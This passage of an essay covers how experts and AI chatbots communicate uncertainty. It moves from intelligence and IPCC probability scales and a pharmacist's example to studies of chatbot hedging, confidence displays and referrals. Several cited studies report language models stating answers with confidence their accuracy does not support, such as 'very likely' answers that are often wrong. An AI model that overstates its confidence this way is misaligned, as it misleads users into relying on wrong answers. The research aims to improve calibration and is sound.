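Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched five phrases to numerical odds. Some fellow analysts, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted it. They thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression, and that fixed terms gave language a false precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully chosen term. He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate.

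Two large organisations have since adopted tables of their own. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts who state a likelihood in words to use one of two fixed sets of terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. The wording differs slightly between the three scales, so each row of this table groups the nearest equivalents.

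| Phrase | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with an 82% chance is "probable" on Kent's scale, "very likely" on ODNI's and "likely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an author who is 95% sure can correctly write either "likely" or "very likely". On all three scales, "likely" includes probabilities on both sides of 75%. Someone whose threshold for acting is 75% therefore can't tell from the word whether to act, even if they know which scale the speaker is using.

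People agree on what a few words for likelihood mean even without a table that defines them. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Numbers beside the words

A scale that assigns probabilities to phrases such as "very likely" helps only readers who know and remember it. Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. In the first two groups, 53% of best guesses fell outside the IPCC's range for the phrase. Printing the range in the sentence reduced this to 41%.

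| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median guess, words only in the sentence | Median guess, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When these terms appeared without numbers, the median reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%.

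Even with the IPCC's numbers in front of them, people put "very unlikely" at 17%, well above the limit of 10%. Some of the sentences they read had double negatives that were hard to follow, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But these probably don't explain the problem, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

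*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same outcome in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's readings closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages. Budescu also recommends changing the numerical ranges to match ordinary usage. About 40% of British and Australian readings fitted a scale based on how Americans use the words, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale.

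These experiments tested people who were reading, whereas a pharmacist speaks to someone who may be worried and in a hurry. Still, "probably, about three times in four" takes hardly longer to say than "probably". Many people avoid exact numbers because they suggest more precision than the speaker has. To address this, the pharmacist can give a range, such as "somewhere between 65% and 85%", preferably with her best estimate. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people trusted a number less when they saw a range without a central figure, but not when they saw both.

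The trust experiments compared numbers with a vague statement that left out how large the uncertainty was. They did not compare "likely" with "70%", so they don't prove that numbers are better than words, although people sometimes take them that way. They do give the pharmacist a reason to avoid saying "there's some uncertainty about this", which would make the man trust her less and give him nothing to act on.

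Giving a number also doesn't make the underlying judgement accurate, as the security officials' "90%" showed. Even so, ODNI's directive notes that an analyst's meaning must be clear before anyone can assess whether the judgement was accurate.

### Which part of the answer is uncertain

Kent describes an officer who briefs his superiors about aerial reconnaissance photographs of another country. The officer says that there is a new airfield at a certain place, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country may lengthen its runways. The photographs confirm the first statement. Somebody knows whether the second is true, but the officer doesn't. Perhaps nobody can know about the third, because the country may not have decided yet.

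The pharmacist's answer has similar parts. She knows that most people can take the two medicines together. She doesn't know whether this is true for someone with the man's kidney function, though a specialist might. Nobody can tell him whether he will be the one patient in 200 who bleeds. If she says only "I'm not sure", he may conclude that she doesn't know her job, or that there is no point in asking anyone else.

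Van der Bles and colleagues cite research suggesting that people intuitively distinguish what someone could know from what nobody can know. It is less clear that people trust experts more when the uncertainty is about something nobody can know. Kerr and colleagues thought people might forgive uncertainty about the future more readily, so they gave some participants the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths and others a forecast for the following week. This made no difference to trust in the source. The comparison only partly fits the pharmacist's case, because no expert in the study admitted to not knowing something that others might know. Whatever its effect on trust, the distinction is worth making because the man needs it to decide whether to ask someone else.

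"Fifty-fifty" can blur the same distinction. A speaker may mean that half of all such patients have a reaction, or that she has no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" for a lack of knowledge. They provide a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree about it. ODNI also separates confidence from likelihood, and forbids analysts to put a level of each in the same sentence. A reader could easily mistake "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" for a statement about high odds. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons contained unexplained confidence language.

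The man should have more confidence in "one in 200" if it comes from a large trial than if it is a guess based on similar drugs, and the pharmacist can tell him which it is in a few words. She should also say what she means by "safe". Budescu and colleagues point out that two people who agree on the odds may still disagree about a forecast because they understand the event differently. The pharmacist may mean that serious bleeding is rare, while the man may think she means that nothing can happen to him.

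### When to send someone elsewhere

A referral is useful if the next person is likely to know the answer. Ringing a doctor who always knew the answer was worth 1 − c to the man, where 1 is the value of a right answer and c is the burden of making the call. If the next person knows the answer only with probability q, and otherwise admits to not knowing, the referral is worth q − c.

He needs 90% confidence before he acts on a "yes" (L = 9). If the pharmacist is 75% sure, acting on her answer is worth 0.75 × 10 − 9 = −1.5. Suppose a kidney specialist would know the answer with probability q = 0.9. If he has to find and ring the specialist himself, the effort subtracts 0.4, so the referral is worth 0.5. If the pharmacist makes the call, his effort subtracts only 0.1, so the referral is worth 0.8. If nobody can answer the question, q is 0 and a referral only wastes his time.

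A pharmacist who refers every customer tells them as little as one who adds a disclaimer to every answer, and she may only be trying to avoid blame. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The pharmacist can follow the same rule by giving the man her best estimate before she refers him.

### The pharmacist's answer

She might say:

"Most people can take these two together. With your kidneys it's probably still safe, about three chances in four, but I haven't dealt with that before. If I'm wrong, you could have a serious bleed. Keep taking the old one, but don't start the new one until I've checked. Waiting until tomorrow won't hurt you. The kidney pharmacist at the hospital sees this every week, so I'll ring her this afternoon and then phone you. Even if she says it's safe, about one person in 200 who takes both has a bleed and the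 other 199 don't, and nobody can tell beforehand which you'll be. If you notice any bleeding, get medical help straight away."

This takes less than a minute. She begins with the part she is sure of and doesn't hedge it, because an unnecessary "I think" would make it harder for him to tell what she actually doubts. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise allow IPCC authors to leave out hedges when the evidence is overwhelming.

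"Probably still safe, about three chances in four" gives the patient a number as well as a word, so he can see that the chance is below his threshold of 90% without knowing any pharmacology. To set a threshold, he needs to know how bad a mistake would be, which he learns from "You could have a serious bleed."

Saying "I haven't dealt with that before" makes it clear that her doubt comes from her own lack of experience with kidney patients. It doesn't weaken what she said about most people, and it suggests that someone with more experience could help.

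She then tells him what to do with each medicine while he waits. "Waiting until tomorrow won't hurt you" is true of this medicine but not of every medicine. If a delay would be dangerous, she should ring the hospital while he is still at the counter.

The pharmacist refers the patient to someone who deals with such cases every week, and she makes the call herself so that she can pass on the names and doses of his drugs and the details of his kidneys, which he might get wrong. She should ask for the other person's opinion before giving her own. The IPCC's guidance recommends something similar for groups of authors, who can write down their individual assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

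"One person in 200" and "the other 199" describe the same risk, first as the chance of harm and then as the chance of avoiding it. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise giving both because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. The words "Nobody can tell beforehand" make clear that the hospital's answer won't remove this last uncertainty, so he shouldn't treat a "yes" as a guarantee.

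In her final sentence, she tells him what to watch for. ODNI similarly asks analysts to name the signs that would change a judgement. If the kidney pharmacist doesn't know either, she should tell him so when she phones, and ask his doctor whether he can have a different medicine.

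## How AI systems should tell people what they are unsure of

When the man asks a chatbot about the two medicines, it replies that he can take them together and adds three paragraphs about how each one works. He can't see the model's probabilities, so he can learn of any doubt in them only from the wording of the answer. Researchers have measured how much of a model's doubt reaches readers, and have tried to convey more of it with hedges, percentages, coloured words and links.

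### What people infer from a fluent answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. None of these models is current. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, then had the model write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across the main experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each.

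The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did. The AUROC, a measure of this separation on which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models and about 0.59 or 0.60 for the people who read the models' explanations. Researchers call this difference the discrimination gap.

People also overestimated how likely the exam answers were to be right, which produced a calibration gap. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. Some of this error may come from the choice of questions. To get a wide range of model confidence, the researchers used a set on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone whose chatbot usually answers everyday questions correctly would expect higher accuracy.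 But a general expectation of high accuracy can't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on whether people gave right answers higher estimates than wrong ones.

Other participants saw explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each question appeared with every version, so the opening words were unrelated to the model's confidence. People still gave higher estimates when the opening words sounded surer. Their estimates also rose with length, from a bare statement of about 9 words to explanations with a median of up to 115. The extra words didn't help participants find the mistakes: the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The man shouldn't feel reassured by the chatbot's three paragraphs, and a developer who wants it to convey its confidence honestly should cut them.

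Steyvers and colleagues then kept only people's estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For all three models, these estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, although they only simulated a chatbot that hedges well.

In the exam experiments, people also had to choose an answer themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but left the accuracy of their answers unchanged. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could learn from a well-placed hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. The man is better off, because he can open a leaflet or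 ring his doctor. A hedge is therefore more useful when the system also suggests a next step.

### Do models mean "very likely" as people do?

Asking a model to hedge isn't enough to make its wording match its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sampled repeated answers from three small open models and measured how well the certainty of the wording matched the agreement among the answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to the agreement. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 with a prompt that asked for hedges. One model, asked who directed *Two of Us*, named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When asked to hedge, it named John Henderson and added that it couldn't be certain. The first answer needed a hedge too, since the model gave a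 different name the second time.

Training models to hedge worked better than asking them to. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the others it agreed with. For example, an answer that agreed with 55% to 70% of them became "likely". After training on these hedged answers, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

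These hedges measure consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain. Some hedges were also hard to understand. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director, which a reader might take as a denial. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but it's probably wrong" would be clearer.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models use particular phrases. They used earlier research on how people interpret 115 phrases, then fitted a value to each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, based on whether the answers were right.

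| Phrase | Value people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

GPT-4o's answers marked "very likely" were right less often than those marked "I think". A reader who took "very likely" in its ordinary sense would act on answers they should have checked. But the exact values come from one set of questions and a prompt that supplied the phrases, and the model may have used some phrases only rarely. The last row is therefore not enough to conclude that every "likely" answer is wrong.

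The phrases still carried some information. When Duan and colleagues interpreted them as people do, the phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests on two models. The exception was GPT-4o on arithmetic problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. Using fitted values instead raised it to about 0.6.

A developer can therefore treat a model's phrases as the hospital treated Tess's numbers. The developer can measure how often the model's "very likely" answers are right on questions like the user's, then replace the phrase with one that people understand to mean that frequency, preferably with a number beside it. Values fitted to one model worked fairly well on others but not perfectly, so each new model needs its own check.

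### Where to put the doubt

The grammar of a hedge can change its effect. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well. Perhaps the impersonal version sounds like a standard disclaimer or a remark about the state of science.

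Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed an AI system's uncertainty information should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from an AI model. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could open links and search the web before deciding.

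Shading the words led people to accept more of the AI system's answers: 73%, compared with 67% in the group without scores. They accepted more of the right answers (89% against 83%) but also more of the wrong ones (57% against 52%).

People who saw a score for each reasoning step agreed with the AI system about as often as people who saw no scores, but they checked less. They opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper gives different figures for link clicks elsewhere, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. People who saw either these scores or a single score were also less confident in their own final answers.

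None of the displays made decisions clearly more accurate. The group without scores got 66% right and the other groups got between 62% and 65%, differences that could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show that shading words is always a bad idea, because the shading used each word's probability while the other two displays used the model's self-reported scores. A word can have a low probability because several wordings would do equally well, and then the red shading marks a choice of style. The researchers also didn't select answers for accurate scores. Models often remain overconfident when they are wrong, the researchers note, and a display can't help people find errors that its scores miss.

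### Labels, percentages and explanations

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 regular users of AI systems in the United States. Each person saw one picture of a chatbot conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and some pictures included a label such as "high confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or a sentence about how far sources agreed.

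People could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Signs of confidence made the same small difference, with ratings of 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. People trusted answers slightly more with labels than with percentages, but no display of confidence clearly raised or lowered trust compared with having none.

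The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong and rose by 0.5 when it was right, and the type of display no longer made a clear difference. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. The displays might have had larger effects if participants had needed to make a decision rather than only give ratings.

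In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the decisions people made with an AI system's help. For their main comparisons, they chose puzzles on which the system was right 60% of the time, so anyone who always followed it would score 60%. On visual-pattern puzzles, people without help got 25% right, while groups that saw the system's answer got between 54% and 61%, whatever else they saw. People who also saw its probabilities corrected 38% of its mistakes, and those who read its explanations corrected only 16%, but with 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

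On logic questions from the US law school admission test, people who read an explanation written by the AI system got 73% right, compared with 49% for those who saw only its answer and 47% for those who saw its probabilities. The people who read explanations accepted more of the system's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

Explanations may have worked for logic questions because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. The man can't check an explanation that way, because he can't tell whether a sentence about enzymes is true. An explanation may affect him more as it affected people in another of the researchers' studies, which was on visual patterns. Explanations in that study raised people's confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

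Cohen and colleagues also calculated what the score on the visual patterns would have been if a program had accepted the AI system's answer when its leading option was far enough ahead, and kept the person's answer otherwise. It would have been 70%, compared with 61% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised this rule after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. But it suggests that a chatbot may help people more by using its confidence to decide what to do next than by showing them a percentage and letting them decide.

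Trust, reliance, checking and accuracy don't change together. A dash in this table means the study didn't measure the effect in a comparable way.

| What people saw | Confidence in the AI system or its answer | Agreement with the AI system | Checking | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Closer to the truth | – | – | No gain |
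| One score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A score for each reasoning step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Less | No clear change |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | More | No clear change | No clear change |
| A high-confidence sign instead of a low one (Warren and colleagues) | Slightly higher | – | – | – |
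| Explanations of logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | No clear change in trust | More when right, less when wrong | – | Higher |

A company would have overlooked the most useful display in the table if it had measured only trust, and might have chosen the display with shaded words if it had measured only agreement.

### Sources to check, or confidence?

Perhaps a chatbot should give a link instead of stating its confidence. Someone who asks whether he can take two medicines together doesn't need to know how sure the model was if he can read on the linked page that he can. A link is also easier to interpret than "85% confident". Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, and some took such a figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant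 that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

People also prefer to check answers against sources. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, the same researchers found that searching online for more information and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways to check an answer. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. They also cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system, though they still relied on it too much.

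But a link can also reassure people who never open it. One interviewee said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In the large experiment, people trusted answers with source icons more than answers with percentages, even though the icons were part of a picture and nobody could open them. Even when a link is real, the page may not support the claim, as the HalluHard test showed.

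Only 14 of the 1,000 people in the survey said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did. A chatbot's stated confidence could help the rest decide which answers to check.

Suppose a long answer makes ten claims, one of them is wrong, and the reader has time to check three. If he picks three at random, he has a 30% chance of finding the mistake. If he picks the three he trusts least, and his judgement is as good as that of the people who read the trivia explanations (an AUROC of 0.59), his chance is about 41%. If he could pick the three the model is least confident about (0.78), it would be about 68%. The last two figures assume that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong claims, and that models can rank the claims within one answer as well as they rank separate answers. The second assumption is probably optimistic.

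Some evidence suggests that people do use confidence in this way. People who saw a confidence score for each reasoning step searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI system got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Among people who saw no scores, search rates didn't clearly differ between the two. The scores helped people target their searches but also reduced the total amount of checking, which may be one reason accuracy didn't rise.

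For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 daily users of language models read long answers. When readers knew little about a subject, they often doubted the whole text and couldn't point to a suspicious claim. The researchers then built a program that collects the doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them by priority, and adds background and suggested actions to each. In a test with limited checking, 18 people worked more efficiently with this program than with simple confidence marks, and found the task less tiring. The test was small, but it supports the view that readers need more than confidence marks.

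A chatbot should say how confident it is in its claims, so that readers know which ones to check. Beside each claim that needs checking, it should quote the supporting passage and link to it. If it has found no such passage, it should say so.

### How a chatbot differs from a pharmacist

When a pharmacist pauses and reaches for a reference book, her customer can tell she may be unsure before she speaks. Written text has no such cues, and people often read more confidence into an algorithm's choices than into a person's. A chatbot therefore has to say explicitly when it is unsure.

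The pharmacist is also answerable for what she says. The man knows where to find her tomorrow, and she could lose her licence over a serious mistake. A chatbot's developer may face consequences for a harmful answer, but the program itself faces none for sounding certain. When it says "I'm confident", he has little reason to believe it unless someone has checked its record. The chatbot can only partly make up for this, by showing him evidence he can check and directing him to a person who will take responsibility for the decision.

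If a patient has used the same pharmacy for years, the pharmacist may know about his kidneys, and he may have learned that her "should be fine" means she hasn't looked it up. A chatbot may start each conversation with no information about him. Its developer may also replace the model between conversations, so what he has learned about how far to trust its "90%" may no longer hold. Developers should keep the meaning of such phrases constant across versions, which requires retesting them each time.

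When many people rely on one AI system, they can also all get the same wrong answer. Suppose that 10,000 people ask about the same two medicines, and that every source gives a wrong answer for 3% of such pairs. If they ask 1,000 pharmacists who make mistakes independently, about 300 people will get a wrong answer, and a second pharmacist will probably correct it. If they all ask one chatbot that answers consistently, there is a 97% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 3% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 300 in both cases, but asking the chatbot again or comparing answers with another user won't reveal its mistake. The developer can, however, correct the answer for everyone at once. It should make errors easy to report and, after a dangerous one, warn the people who received the same answer if it can still reach them.

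The chatbot's greatest advantage is that testers can ask it thousands of questions. If a pharmacist says "probably" on 20 answers in a test and 16 of them are right, her true accuracy on such answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If a chatbot says it on 1,000 answers and 800 are right, the range is about 77% to 82%. The chatbot also doesn't get tired, and in a new conversation it doesn't remember its earlier answers. People can reasonably expect a chatbot's "three chances in four" to be based on a record of past answers, whereas a pharmacist's may have to rest on her judgement.

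### When to answer, ask, search or refer

Because of these differences, the best response depends on what is preventing the man from getting a reliable answer. A chatbot can search quickly and answer at any hour, but it can't examine him, and its only information about him comes from what he says and what is in his records.

| The problem | What the chatbot should do | In the man's case |
|---|---|---|
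| None that could affect the decision | Answer without a hedge | Most people can take the two together |
| The fact is probably in print, but the model is unsure of it | Search, then quote and link to the passage | Whether the leaflet lists the other medicine |
| The answer depends on something only the user knows | Ask | His kidneys and his doses |
| Doubt remains, but a guess would help | Guess, and mark the doubtful claim | Whether his kidneys make a difference |
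| A guess would be close to chance, or people would ignore the warning | Decline, and say what is missing | A combination that no study covers |
| Someone else is likely to know | Refer, and make the referral easy | A pharmacist who specialises in kidney patients |
| Nobody can know | Say so, and give the rate | Whether he will be the one in 200 who bleeds |

Several of these can apply to one question. The chatbot should usually search early, because the user has to wait only a few seconds. Answering a question takes the user some effort, so the chatbot should ask one only if the reply could change its advice.

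Such a question can be very useful even when the chatbot is usually right. Suppose that "yes, take both" is 98% likely to be right for people with healthy kidneys and 60% likely for people with poor kidneys, and that one in ten people who ask has poor kidneys. If the chatbot says yes to everyone, it will be right 94% of the time. That is above the 90% threshold of a user with L = 9, but the answer is far below that threshold for people with poor kidneys. On the scale used earlier, acting on this answer is worth 0.942 × 10 − 9 = 0.42 on average. If the chatbot asks about kidneys first and says yes only to people with healthy ones, the average rises to 0.9 × (0.98 × 10 − 9) = 0.72, even if everyone else gets no answer. The effort of answering one question is small compared with this gain.

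A chatbot should hedge when it has searched and asked questions but is still unsure. It seldom knows how sure the user needs to be, so giving a guess with its chance of being right is usually better than refusing to answer. Dangerous questions are an exception, because some people will act on the guess whatever the warning. The chatbot should never attach the same hedge to every claim, because people would then lose confidence in its good answers as well as its bad ones.

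A referral from a chatbot usually leaves more of the work to the user. The referral to a kidney specialist was worth 0.8 to the man when his pharmacist made the call, but 0.5 when he had to make it himself. The chatbot can't make the call unless he has given it a way to contact people, but it can tell him whom to ask and write out the question. If this reduced his effort from 0.4 to 0.25, the referral would be worth 0.65.

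### The chatbot's answer

Before it answers, a good chatbot would look up both leaflets and ask the man for his doses and whether he has any kidney, liver or bleeding problems. He replies that his kidneys don't work well. It could then write:

"Most people can take these two medicines together, according to the leaflet for your new one, which I've quoted and linked below. I'm not sure whether you can, because I found nothing about people with kidneys like yours. My best guess is that it's still safe, but in tests on questions like this one, about one in four of my guesses was wrong. If I'm wrong here, you could have a serious bleed, so my guess isn't a good enough reason to start the new medicine."

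"Ring your pharmacist or doctor today to ask whether it's safe to take both medicines, and what to do about them until you have an answer. I've written out the names, the doses and what you told me about your kidneys, so you can read them over the phone. Even if they say it's safe, about one in 200 people who take both has a bleed and the other 199 don't, and nobody can tell beforehand which you'll be. If you notice any bleeding, get medical help straight away."

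The chatbot, like the pharmacist, begins with what it is sure of and says "I'm not sure" only about the one claim in doubt. It leaves out the three paragraphs about how the medicines work, which would have made the answer more convincing but no easier for him to judge.

The pharmacist's licence and name gave him some reason to believe her, so she didn't need to quote a leaflet. The chatbot's link lets him check the first claim. Her "three chances in four" was a personal estimate, but the chatbot's figure comes from a test. A developer that hasn't run such a test should leave the figure out.

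She could also promise to ring the hospital and phone him back. The chatbot can't follow up his case, so it mustn't write as though somebody will. She told him that waiting until tomorrow wouldn't hurt him. She could judge this because she knew what the medicine was for and could see how he was. The chatbot has only what he typed, so it tells him to ask whether he can wait.
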